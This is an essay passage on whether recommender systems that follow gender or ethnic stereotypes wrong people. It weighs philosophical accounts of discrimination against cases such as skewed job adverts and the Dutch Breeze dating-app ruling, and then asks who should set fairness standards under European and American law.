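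If generalising isn't wrong in itself, it may be wrong because of its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a harm-based account, on which discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. Arneson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen give extra weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. The harm can also build up over many acts that each contribute only a little.

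The harm-based account easily separates the two examples, because missing a job does more harm than missing a film. But its verdict on the adverts depends on how many of the women who didn't see the vacancy would have wanted it, which nobody knows. If none would have, and they saw adverts they preferred, they have no complaint on this account.

Critics reply that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone. In the encyclopedia's example, an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women. He hides his motive, she soon finds a better-paid job, and the firing has no effect on other women. The firing still seems wrong. A defender can say the employer shows bad character but doesn't act wrongly, which many people will find hard to accept. Arneson's better reply is that a general rule against discrimination may prevent more harm than letting people judge each case for themselves, even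 if breaking the rule sometimes harms no one.

That reply suits a platform, which already works by general rules and can't find out how much each missing advert harms each user. It supports a rule against withholding job adverts from women, even though many of them wouldn't have applied. It gives much less support to a similar rule for film recommendations, which would make many lists worse and prevent little harm.

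### Treating people as individuals

People who object to a stereotype often say that it fails to treat them as individuals, but that can't mean nobody may ever generalise. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that what matters is respect for people's autonomy, and Beeghly sets out two conditions for this. Anyone judging a woman must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and must not predict her choices in a way that disparages her ability to make them. Expecting a woman to pick up a baby at a party in the belief that biology leaves her no choice breaks the second condition, but merely thinking it likely does not.

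A person's viewing history is evidence of how they have used their freedom, if only in a small way. A film service that bases its recommendations on each person's history therefore passes this test, even if it recommends more romances to women. It fails if it recommends romances to a woman who watches only war films.

The adverts are more doubtful. Suppose 20% of men and 2% of women read about engines, and 6% of these readers would click on the mechanic's advert, compared with 1% of everybody else, regardless of gender. Then 2% of men and 1.1% of women would click, so the generalisation that women are less likely to click is accurate. But software that relied on gender alone would rank a woman who reads about engines below a man who doesn't, although she is six times as likely to click.

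Lippert-Rasmussen proposes instead that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. Oddly, this means that an operator who removes gender from a recommender fails to treat users as individuals if gender still improves the predictions after the software has taken everything else into account. Eidelson's conditions don't have this result, because gender isn't evidence of anything a person has chosen to do with her life.

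Beeghly doubts that either version explains what is wrong with stereotyping. A lost five-year-old who asks someone in a uniform for help judges a stranger by group membership but does nothing wrong. Both versions allow this because the child has nothing else to go on, but they also seem to excuse too much. Beeghly imagines a bigot on a passing bus who sees gay protesters and thinks of them as degenerates. He can't find out anything about them as individuals, so he may satisfy both versions, yet he surely wrongs them. Lippert-Rasmussen's version also doesn't explain why we owe this care to people and not to cups in a cupboard. Beeghly concludes that the complaint holds only in some cases and always rests on something deeper, such as respect. Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen can accept most of this, because neither claims that all wrongful discrimination is a failure to treat people as individuals.

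The bigot's excuse has a parallel in advertising. Facebook knows little about a new user, so judging her by gender might pass the test, even though she would still lose the same job. The parallel isn't exact, because what counts as "reasonably available" depends on how hard the information is to get. The man on the bus would have to get off to find out more, while Facebook could ask new users what kind of work they want.

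### What a recommendation expresses

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on what it means in its social setting, and neither the person's intentions nor anyone's hurt feelings settle this. For example, a school that seats pupils by surname to keep an assembly orderly doesn't demean them, but seating them by race for the same reason does, because of the history of segregation. Hellman adds that the person discriminating must have enough power or status to put others down.

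A garage that tells Facebook not to show its vacancy to women repeats the old message that the trade isn't for them. When nobody has given such an instruction, it is less clear what message is sent by the way the software delivers the ad. Recommending a romance to a woman doesn't normally rank women below men, though a service could come closer to doing so by filling a row marked "for women" with films it treats as trivial.

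A flattering association can also demean people. Blum's example is the image of Black Americans as good dancers, which comes from a picture of slaves as carefree that helped white people justify slavery. The belief that women are good with small children also sounds like praise, but people have long used it to argue that women belong at home. On this view, the nursery adverts that went almost entirely to women may be more troubling than the romances, even though both follow a pleasant stereotype.

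People disagree about what acts express, and if neither intentions nor reactions settle the matter, it's hard to see what does. Hellman replies that interpreting an act takes judgement, as interpreting a law or a novel does, and that disagreement doesn't make every interpretation equally good.

Recommendations raise a further difficulty, because hardly anyone can see that different groups are shown different things. A woman who never sees the mechanic's advert receives no message. This doesn't necessarily defeat Hellman's account, since a manager who quietly throws away every application from a woman demeans the applicants even if nobody finds out. The meaning of the rule would be plain to anyone who learned of it. But a job advert losing an auction by 0.3 cents doesn't resemble any practice that people recognise as putting women down.

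Once Global Witness published its results, Meta knew about the pattern, and a decision to leave it alone could express the view that women's access to these jobs doesn't matter much. So a hidden difference can probably demean people, but only if somebody is responsible for a rule or decision with a recognisable meaning.

### The freedom to shape one's life

According to Sophia Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020), discrimination can wrong people by subordinating them, depriving them of a basic good, or taking away what she calls deliberative freedom. This freedom includes deciding how to live "without having to treat certain traits as costs" (quoted in Lippert-Rasmussen, *Moreau on Discrimination*, 2020). A woman lacks it if she can't think about becoming a mechanic without wondering whether any garage would hire her. But she doesn't have to treat her gender as a disadvantage when choosing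 a film, whichever films are recommended first.

Hidden skew fits this definition badly. A woman who never learns of the vacancy doesn't treat her gender as a drawback, because she never considers the job. The software narrows her options before she starts to deliberate. Moreau could still object on her other grounds, since the chance to work is plausibly a basic good and keeping women out of a trade helps to subordinate them.

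Lippert-Rasmussen raises a related problem. Suppose every job pays women 10% less, so that an officer earns $90,000 instead of $100,000 and a lawyer $180,000 instead of $200,000. This is plainly wrong, but it doesn't change which job a woman should choose, so it seems not to affect her deliberations. Moreau answers that being a woman would still weigh on her as she made her choices. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this stretches the idea of deliberation too far. He also considers his example unlike any familiar form of discrimination, but the salary advice from chatbots comes fairly close, because if a chatbot tells women in every occupation to ask for less, no occupation becomes relatively less attractive to them.

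They also disagree about whose preferences create the burden. Moreau thinks people have a complaint when they bear a burden because of what others want for them, but not when it comes from what those others want for their own lives. The companies that outbid Lambrecht and Tucker's advert for science careers wanted women as customers and had no view on where they should work, so on Moreau's view the women who missed the advert may have no complaint.

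Lippert-Rasmussen finds the distinction puzzling. If an employer appoints only male managers to please male staff, it makes no difference to a woman who wants the job whether the men simply dislike taking orders from a woman or think that no woman should be a manager. He seems right, and the reason also makes no difference to a woman who doesn't see a job ad because a shop outbid the employer for the ad space.

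### Inequality between groups

In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), which is mainly about racial segregation in the United States, Elizabeth Anderson argues that inequality between groups is unjust when it results from or reinforces relations in which one group has more power or standing than another.

An accurate generalisation can help uphold this kind of inequality by keeping women away from a trade because few women are in it, which keeps their numbers low. Drawing on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, Beeghly describes stereotypes in general as controlling images that keep people in their social place, and argues that true ones can do this as well as false ones. The mechanic's advert is a clear case for this account because work affects income and independence. The romances matter only if they belong to a larger pattern, such as an expectation that women will look after everybody's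 feelings, and even then a film list contributes very little.

Lippert-Rasmussen points to a gap in arguments of this form: a pattern can be bad even if not every act that contributes to it is wrong. Global warming is bad, but one passenger's flight to Toronto makes virtually no difference to it, and some people would say the passenger does nothing wrong. Similarly, one missing advert hardly changes the position of women.

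This is a serious problem if the account is meant to judge individual employers. It is less serious for a platform like Meta, where a single ranking rule decides which jobs millions of people see. The weak point in the argument against Meta is that nobody has measured how much job recommendations widen existing gaps.

### Beliefs, and systems that have none

Rima Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* (2019) argues that a belief about someone can wrong them even if nobody acts on it. In a well-known example from this debate, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995 when a woman took him for an attendant and asked him for her coat. Most of the Black men in the club were attendants, so her guess had statistical support, but it was still insulting.

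The usual objection is that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that morality can't require anyone to ignore it. Defenders of Basu's position reply that morality can affect how much evidence is enough. The more a mistaken belief would insult someone, the more evidence a person needs before settling on it. On this view, the woman at the club could take the statistics into account but had to treat the matter as open until she knew more.

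A system can estimate that 1.5% of women and 2% of men will click on a job advert without believing that either group doesn't want the job. An engineer who concludes that women don't want to be mechanics, and so sees no need to check the system, does hold such a belief. Film recommendations are different because a wrong guess does very little harm. Beeghly describes a 1960s photograph of Barbara Gittings, with short hair, picketing for gay rights. Gittings was a lesbian and wanted people to think so, and someone who tentatively assumes this from the photograph does nothing wrong.

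Blum thinks people can hold stereotypes without believing them, which leaves room for software to stereotype even though it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Someone who grips her bag as a Black man passes may never have thought that Black men are dangerous, but her behaviour reveals the association. A podcast model that links sport with men is similar, at least in how it works.

Blum's condition of rigidity, which describes people who fail to notice evidence against a stereotype, is harder to apply to a recommender. A recommender retrains on new data, which makes it more open to correction than most people are. But it can't learn how women would respond to an advert they never see, so the evidence against the stereotype is never produced.

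The encyclopedia distinguishes two ways of disadvantaging someone "because of" a trait. On the motivational approach, somebody must treat the trait as a reason, which software presumably can't do. On the explanatory approach, the trait only has to cause the disadvantage. Counterfactual fairness involves the same causal question. According to an objection by Lily Hu that the encyclopedia cites, both also have the same problem of deciding what else would change with a person's gender.

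The explanatory approach works better for finding discrimination in software, and the motivational one for deciding whom to blame. Eidelson holds that discrimination is disrespectful when somebody fails to give another person's interests their proper weight. Facebook's auction factors in a person's interest in finding work only through the chance of a click, so it doesn't discount women's interests in particular. The managers who know about the skew can discount them. A system without beliefs can therefore stereotype people in Beeghly's sense, but any disrespect comes from the people who run it.

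### Measuring representational harm

Researchers have tried to measure representational harm in two different ways. Beattie and colleagues measured associations between topics and gender inside a podcast model. They treat these associations as a sign of potential harm, though listeners never see the measurements. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked people how mistakes in image search affected them.

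They began by asking 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically associated with women or men. An object counted as stereotyped if more than half of the people asked about it agreed. Only 13 objects qualified, including handbags and ovens for women and ties and trucks for men. Nobody chose "keyboard", although earlier researchers had treated a link between keyboards and men as a harmful stereotype. Experts can evidently be wrong when they rely on their own sense of what is stereotyped.

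In the next experiment, 600 people saw a mock page of search results with labelling errors. Some saw pictures of women wrongly labelled as containing an oven, some saw pictures of men with the same error, and some saw pictures of women labelled as containing a bowl. Other participants saw versions with hair dryers and toothbrushes. The stereotyped errors made no significant difference to people's beliefs about women, their attitudes, or how they labelled new pictures. This is consistent with other research, where the evidence that such images have a lasting effect is also weak.

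People did say that stereotyped errors felt worse. The table shows the average difference on a scale from 0 to 9 in two experiments, one with 100 people and one with 300. A positive number means the stereotyped error bothered people more.

| Stereotyped error compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral error (100 people) | +1.06 | +0.18 (could be chance) |
| Neutral error (300 people) | +0.67 | +0.33 |
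| Error that goes against the stereotype (300 people) | +0.25 | −0.34 |

Men were more upset by errors that went against a stereotype, such as a skirt wrongly detected on a man, than by errors that matched one. This difference came from errors about things people wear, and men rated the two kinds of error about equally for other objects.

Wang and colleagues suggest that men's reaction may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that designers should give it less weight if it does. An operator who tried only to minimise reported distress would stop showing make-up to men, which would enforce the stereotype. But deciding whose distress to discount requires a moral judgement about which complaints are fair, so surveys of felt harm can inform the philosophical accounts but can't replace them.

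The results also apply only partly to recommendations. Participants rated errors that the researchers had pointed out to them, while a woman who gets a list of romances sees no error and usually doesn't know what men get. The differences in ratings were also only about one point or less on a ten-point scale.

### Where the accounts agree and where they divide

In *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025), Beeghly considers most of these accounts and rejects each as a complete theory. According to Puddifoot's *Book Review* (2026), Beeghly argues that stereotyping can be wrong because it ignores individuality, expresses prejudice, harms or disrespects people, or undermines their freedom and equality. These wrongs often occur together, but none is present in every case. She calls this position radical pluralism and relies heavily on testimony from people who have been stereotyped.

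Puddifoot admires Beeghly's book but doubts that it can settle disputes. Beeghly defines stereotyping so broadly that everybody has experienced it, so someone has to decide whose experience counts most. Giving priority to victims of the worst stereotyping assumes that we already know what makes it bad. Beeghly answers that people, including social scientists and ethicists, should work this out together. Recommenders make it harder to rely on experience, because people can't testify about adverts they never saw.

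Even so, the accounts agree on a good deal. Suppose the woman who reads about engines wants a job, and the system doesn't show her the mechanic's advert because of her gender. The trade has long excluded women, and the company knows what its software does. She loses something important, the system ignores the evidence of her interest, and an old inequality continues. This would be hard to defend on any of the accounts. None of them gives much reason to object when a woman who has watched fifty romances is offered another. Following a stereotype is harder to defend when the stakes are high, when the system neglects evidence about the individual, or when the group has a history of exclusion, and easier to defend when people can easily find the options they weren't shown.

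The accounts disagree when only some of these factors are present, as with a man who would like to work in a nursery but never sees the advert. Eidelson's conditions and Moreau's idea of deliberative freedom apply to him as much as to a woman. Anderson's concern with group inequality applies less directly, because men as a group don't have lower standing. Her defenders can reply that keeping men out of childcare also keeps it women's work, but that makes his exclusion a problem mainly for women, and he seems to have a complaint of his own.

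The two accounts also differ on the case of a woman who would never have applied to the garage. She loses nothing, so on the harm-based account she has no complaint beyond the general rule, while Eidelson could still say that someone failed to consider her interests.

Better predictions wouldn't resolve the sharpest disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every prediction. Facebook might rely only on what each woman had read, done and asked for, and still show the mechanic's advert to few women. An operator who cared only about treating people as individuals would then have nothing left to correct. On Anderson's view, the result could still be unjust if it kept women in a weaker position, and the operator would have a reason to show the advert to more of them.

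## Who should set the standard

If better predictions can't settle which jobs a platform should show to whom, someone has to decide. In 2023, the dating app Breeze asked a public body for help with a similar choice.

### The Breeze ruling

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses Breeze, a dating app founded in 2020 by graduates of Delft University of Technology, with about 30,000 active users a month. The app shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. If two people like each other, they pick a time and place for a date without chatting online first, and pay for the match. The algorithm uses profile texts and earlier likes, and favours profiles with a high chance of a match. Because Breeze users can't keep rejecting suggestions until they find someone who suits them, as users of many other apps can, its ranking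 has more influence on whom they meet.

Some users told Breeze in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. Breeze examined its app and concluded that the app probably showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. It reasoned that most of its users are light-skinned and that people often prefer to date within their own ethnic group, so dark-skinned users match less often and the algorithm ranks them lower. Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to correct this, and whether raising dark-skinned users' chances would amount to favouring them.

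In decision 2023-82, the Institute replied that Breeze may adjust its algorithm and must do so. It treated the app as a service and held that when a service works much worse for one ethnic group, that group has less access to it. It found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had neither users' ethnicity nor their photographs, but it did find indirect discrimination, because an apparently neutral ranking put dark-skinned users at a disadvantage. Users may still choose their dates by ethnicity, but the company may not amplify those choices.

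The Institute also held that a correction would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one. The distinction matters because Dutch law allows positive discrimination only in reasonable proportion to the inequality it addresses. When Eindhoven University of Technology temporarily reserved all its academic vacancies for women, the Institute rejected the plan as too blunt. It later accepted a version limited to disciplines where women made up less than 35% of staff.

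The Breeze decision rests on thin evidence, because the Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without any statistics on how often the app showed each group. Breeze didn't try to justify the effect, so the Institute never tested a justification. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a justification might have succeeded. Finding people suitable dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, and the algorithm probably produces more matches than random suggestions would. Breeze would have had more trouble showing that no other workable method does this with less harm to dark-skinned users. The decision, which is advisory like the one on Facebook's job adverts, is therefore better authority on who is responsible for a ranking than on whether this ranking was unlawful.

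The decision also leaves the standard unclear. If showing dark-skinned users less often is discrimination, the standard is statistical parity in how often people appear. If the fault is amplifying users' preferences, reproducing them without amplification might be acceptable. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) interprets the decision as a duty to stop predictions from being less accurate for dark-skinned users. An app could meet that standard and still show one group less often than the other.

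It is hard to separate reproducing a group difference from amplifying it. Suppose, for example, that users like 30% of the light-skinned profiles they see and 24% of the dark-skinned ones, and the app's predictions differ only by group.

| Whom the app shows | How often it shows a dark-skinned user, compared with a light-skinned one | Likes a dark-skinned user gets, compared with a light-skinned one |
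|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally often | 100% | 80% |
| People in proportion to their popularity | 80% | 64% |
| Only the most popular | 0% | 0% |

The middle policy does more than copy users' tastes, because it counts them twice, once when the app decides whom to show and again when users decide whom to like. Only the first policy leaves the difference at the size users' own choices produce.

### Whether doing nothing is neutral

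Weerts and colleagues wrote partly in response to a worry that corrections to algorithms could count as quotas under EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union has been strict about quotas. In *Kalanke* (1995), it struck down a German rule that automatically gave a post to a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for individual men. If every correction to an algorithm counted as a quota, few would be upheld, because software applies them automatically.

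They reply that this worry depends on the uncorrected system being neutral, and they give three reasons it may not be. The data may measure the wrong thing, as when past hires are used to measure ability but partly reflect recruiters' prejudice. The model may predict less accurately for a minority. And even an accurate prediction doesn't determine how it should be used. Austria's public employment service planned to give less support to job seekers with very good or very poor prospects, and called its system neutral. Sweden used similar predictions to give more support to people with the worst prospects.

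All three rest on the assumption that the present state of society is a neutral starting point. Weerts and colleagues would replace the duty not to discriminate with a duty to take active steps against discrimination, similar to the duty European employers already have to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers.

The argument refutes the claim that Breeze was neutral, because Breeze chose to rank people by their chance of a match when it could have shown the newest members first or a random selection. But it doesn't establish which ranking is right. Weerts and colleagues themselves warn that if nobody knows how much of a difference comes from biased measurement, a correction can go too far and may then become positive action after all. Someone who wants the app to follow users' preferences can accept that no ranking is neutral and still defend this one on its merits.

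### Preferences about whom to date

The case for following preferences is stronger in dating than in film or job recommendations. Nobody is entitled to a date with anybody, and most people would resent a company that tried to improve their desires. A woman who wants to meet only women doesn't need to justify that to an app. Preferences about religion or culture can also reflect the life somebody hopes to share with a partner.

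*Recommend Me?* (Smith, Satwani and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of what happens when dating apps ignore users' wishes about whom they meet. It reports online discussions with seven users. One wanted to meet women, but men kept seeing and liking her profile, which wasted everyone's time. A South Asian man received a racist message from someone outside the group he had asked to meet. Another participant pointed out that more varied suggestions could match transgender people with users who hate them. Equal exposure on a dating app can therefore hurt the people it is supposed to help, which is rarely true of equal exposure to job adverts.

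Smith and colleagues, however, cite earlier work arguing that an app may sometimes have a duty to override users' stated preferences that reflect and amplify discrimination. Showing someone a profile doesn't oblige them to like it. One participant wanted apps to present a world without racism, in which users meet all kinds of people. Another suspected that dating is inherently unfair and that people may not want apps to make it "too fair".

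An app's recommendations may reflect other people's preferences rather than the user's own. Breeze had no ethnic filter, but its algorithm learned from what other people had liked. A user who had never cared about ethnicity could still have seen few dark-skinned profiles because earlier users had passed them over. Respect for intimate choice can't justify that, because this user didn't make the choice. One of the seven participants proposed that apps should "follow explicit user preferences, but not implicit ones", which would protect both this user and the woman who wanted to meet women.

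That rule would make an app's suggestions worse, because people don't state everything they want and the app would have to ignore their past likes. It also leaves open whether an app should offer an ethnic filter at all, as some American ones do. A reasonable compromise is for the app to learn from a user's own likes but not rank a profile lower for that user because of what other users liked. This would leave some ethnic differences in recommendations, which a supporter of full parity would object to.

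### Users and the people they are shown

Users have the best claim to decide what appears on their own lists, because they know their tastes and have to live with the results. Their claim is weaker when the lists harm other people. Employers, for example, might be satisfied with a list that left out women if it still filled their vacancies. Users also see only their own recommendations. Several of the dating-app users said it was hard to judge whether the app treated them fairly, because they didn't know how it worked.

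The people whose profiles, work or products a system recommends lose when it hides them, and they notice harms that a designer may miss. Smith and colleagues asked their participants to speak as people being recommended, and also recruited six people who post videos or art online. Each of the 13 participants described unfair treatment, set goals for a platform and tried to invent a way to measure those goals.

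The creators mostly complained that they got too little exposure, while the dating-app users mostly complained about being shown to the wrong people. One creator proposed keeping the average exposure of different demographic groups within 5% of each other. Others wanted exposure to depend on quality, which is hard to measure. A dating-app user suggested counting how many people the app shows to someone who would reject them outright, for instance because of their gender. Another would have been satisfied if a profile reached at least 50 to 60% of the people it was meant for.

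They also disagreed about what would be fair. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, which she regarded as theft from artists. A man in the same group makes such art, and a ban would have felt unfair to him. No measure could have satisfied both. (The musicians whom Ferraro and colleagues interviewed were unusual in agreeing that platforms should promote women.)

Participants distrusted their own measures too. One feared that developers would stop caring about people's experiences once a number looked right. Another pointed out that a platform could reach its target for a small group by being so unpleasant that the group leaves. These concerns are good reasons to keep asking people, including those who have left, rather than rely on a single measure they once approved.

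The study's 13 participants, most of them white women, can't represent everyone such platforms recommend. Only two of the dating-app users described themselves as anything other than white, so the study is weak evidence about the ethnic pattern at Breeze. It is better evidence that the two kinds of platform need different measures. Participants in all four discussions wanted people of diverse backgrounds to design these measures, and six of the 13 wanted users to take part.

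Later work looks at how far people outside the technical team can join in the assessment itself. *I think this is fair* (2025) examines how stakeholders make decisions when assessing an AI system's fairness. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) covers the processes, criteria and tools for involving the people a system affects.

Affected groups aren't the same as users or the people on the list. A woman who never sees the advert for a mechanic's job may not know that she belongs to a group with a complaint. Organisations can discover such patterns on her behalf, as campaigners did before the Dutch and French rulings on job adverts. But women don't all want the same thing from a recommender, and they didn't elect the organisations that speak for them. A group's representatives have a strong claim to say what harms its members and to start a case, but a weaker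 claim to decide how much everyone else should give up.

### Companies and professionals

The platform has the data and can change the ranking quickly. Breeze shows that a company may raise a problem nobody has forced it to reveal. But a platform that sets the standard judges its own conduct, and it usually earns money from the matches or sales that its ranking produces. Burke says a recommender should ultimately maximise the system owner's benefit. He includes in that benefit customer satisfaction, compliance with the law and any social mission the owner has, but the owner still decides how much each is worth.

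Interviews suggest that large companies have no settled method for such decisions. In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommenders at seven companies, each with over a billion customers a year (*Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, 2025). Every company had a fairness team, but it typically became involved only once the system was ready for testing on real users. Most interviewees could decide for themselves whether to take its advice. One would normally remove a single piece of data on request, but said anything requiring a lot of work needed "another broader discussion".

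In a typical project, the interviewees wrote more than five new fairness measures. They described their first attempts as based on intuition, and often couldn't reuse earlier measures because nobody had documented them. One complained that there was no convincing standard procedure for trading off one group of users against another. Another found it almost impossible to ensure equal treatment across thousands of groups. The interviewees cared about fairness, but they had little time for it and treated system failures as more urgent. Practice may have changed since 2022, and people who agree to such an interview probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do.

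*RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) used interviews with practitioners to begin a guide for choosing among the dozens of published fairness measures. Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023), in *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems*, also conclude that practitioners need more support. An engineer can use a guide to find the measure that fits a given goal, but the company still has to choose the goal.

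People within an organisation devoted to fairness may disagree about what it means. Kiva is a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers, many of them in poorer countries. *The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023) identifies four ideas of fairness from interviews with 23 Kiva employees. Under a consequence-based idea, Kiva might promote the loans likely to do the most good. A contract-based idea would give every borrower a fair chance of being seen, and a duty-based one would apply the same rules consistently, whatever the outcome. A character-based idea considers what kind of person somebody is, for instance whether a lender has reason to trust them. The study found tensions between these ideas. Its evidence comes from Kiva's staff, and borrowers might rank the four differently.

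Careers advisers, doctors and editors have a different claim to setting the standard, because they often know consequences that users don't. An adviser can warn a 15-year-old that dropping maths rules out most engineering degrees. This knowledge is a good reason to let advisers decide which facts a careers recommender must show, but it gives them no special authority over how much a student should value engineering. Professions can also have blind spots. The review *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (2023) found that researchers always define fairness from the job candidate's side. Those definitions would not cover an employer from a minority whose vacancies a job board hides.

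### Stating the conflict and combining the claims

Burke's *multisided fairness* makes such omissions visible by separating fairness to consumers, who receive recommendations, from fairness to providers. When a bank recommends its own credit cards, only consumers can be treated unfairly. On Kiva, fairness mainly concerns people seeking loans, because lenders are in effect donors. A home rental site may need to be fair to both sides, since tenants and landlords can both belong to minorities. On a dating app, each user is both a consumer and a provider. A Breeze user wants to see attractive profiles and also wants others to see theirs, and a correction that gets their profile shown more may make the profiles they see slightly less attractive to them.

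Burke also sketches a way of sharing out exposure among providers. The platform gives each provider an artificial budget, and providers bid for places in people's recommendations. If there are $p$ providers from a protected group, $q$ others and a total budget $B$, each provider receives

$$\frac{B}{2p} \text{ (protected group)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{B}{2q} \text{ (others)}$$

so that the two groups have equal purchasing power. With 10 minority-owned businesses, 90 others and a budget of 1,800, each minority-owned business gets 90 and each of the others gets 10. Somebody who thinks that every business deserves the same chance would give each of them 18. Burke's framework shows clearly who is competing with whom, but the formula already contains an answer to how much each side should get.

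Burke, Voida and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice* that a single measure chosen in advance poorly suits situations with several competing claims. They use social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's rankings into one decision. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) apply the same theory in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* to recommenders that have to satisfy several kinds of fairness at once.

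Suppose Kiva has one place left on a lender's page and ranks four loans for it in three ways, by the lender's taste, by fairness between regions, and by the need to fund loans before their listings expire. A Borda count gives a loan three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for each last.

| Loan | Lender's taste | Regions | Expiry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
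| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Loan B wins because it comes second in all three rankings. If Kiva counted only first places, A, C and D would tie and B would come last. If it used the Borda count but gave the lender's taste five times the weight, A would win by 15 points to 14. Voting rules handle competing claims more openly than a formula chosen by one engineer, and they make compromises easier to find. But somebody still has to decide who gets a vote, how much each vote counts and which rule to use. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

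These claims to set the standard conflict less if each covers a different part of the decision. Users can decide what they see when the effects fall mainly on them. The people a system recommends, and the groups it affects, are best placed to report harm, and platforms should measure it because only they have the data. When one person's convenience deprives another of a job or equal access to a service, there is a good case for a legal minimum that none of these parties can waive.

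### European law

Legislators can bind every platform at once, and voters can remove them. Regulators and courts hear both sides and have to give reasons. But the rules these bodies make are general and usually come late. A majority may also care little about a small minority's complaints. As de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, current discrimination law has no rule for how to measure discrimination in a digital system.

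The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists systems for placing targeted job adverts as high-risk, along with software that filters applications. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act sets no limit on how large a group difference may be. It may also be unclear whether the Act covers a system that delivers adverts of every kind, but Meta asks employers to label job adverts, which would make it harder for the company to deny that its system places them.

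These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for job advertising and the other uses on that list. Under the postponed timetable, the duties don't yet bind anyone. Discrimination law applies in the meantime, and it was enough for the rulings on Breeze and Facebook.

To check whether a correction works, Breeze would need to know users' ethnicity, and European data protection law generally forbids companies to process that information. Users can consent, but those who do may not be typical. The AI Act allows developers to use such data to correct bias under strict conditions, but only for high-risk systems, and dating apps aren't on the high-risk list. The Commission's 2025 proposal would extend the permission to other AI systems.

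Breeze can take some steps without the data. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest reducing *popularity bias*, the tendency of recommenders to show popular items even more than their popularity warrants. For example, an app could show Ben to Anna whenever it shows Anna to Ben. If every active user gets five suggestions a day, the app would then also show each of them to five people a day. Nobody has yet shown whether this would reduce ethnic differences at Breeze. Breeze also used to arrange dates only in bars, which could put off Muslims who don't drink. It now lets people choose their own meeting place.

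Under the Digital Services Act, another European law, online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. They must also assess every year whether their services, including recommendations and advertising, create systemic risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and must act to reduce those risks. This comes close to the active duty that Weerts and colleagues want, but it applies only to the largest platforms, and Breeze is far too small to be covered.

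A right to switch off profiling does little for users if the platform keeps switching it back on. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed but returned users to the profiled one whenever they closed the app. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in its favour. According to *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right to set a chronological feed* (Golunova, 2025), the court held that making people choose again each time wore them down and infringed their autonomy. It gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for Dutch users, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

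The order protects people who know what they want from a feed, but it does little about group differences. A chronological feed still depends on who someone follows, and the case didn't concern adverts, so a woman who turned off profiling in her feed might still not see the advert for the mechanic's job.

Regulators also need to know what to investigate. *Rechtsbescherming tegen algoritmische discriminatie in Europa* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, finds that equality bodies struggle to do their work because there is little clear information on which algorithms public authorities use. Without evidence of their own, these bodies depend on campaigners who run tests or on companies that report themselves, as Breeze did. Two EU directives from 2024 aim to strengthen equality bodies.

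### American law

In the United States, the nearest equivalent of indirect discrimination is *disparate impact*, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids in employment. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible and directing agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

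Supporters of this policy argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their numbers by race and sex, which itself treats people as members of groups. Weerts and colleagues would answer that the existing numbers aren't a neutral baseline. This dispute also divides the philosophers, but here the side that holds office decides what the government enforces.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII. But that law was written for employers, employment agencies and unions, and how far it applies to an advertising platform is disputed. States can go further. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in recruitment in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent.

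The answer also depends on what the system recommends. Yan and colleagues note that American law forbids racial discrimination in job recommendations but not in dating recommendations. In the Netherlands, the Institute applied equal treatment law to both. A dating app could therefore have to correct its ranking in Amsterdam but not in New York, even if its users behaved the same way in both cities.
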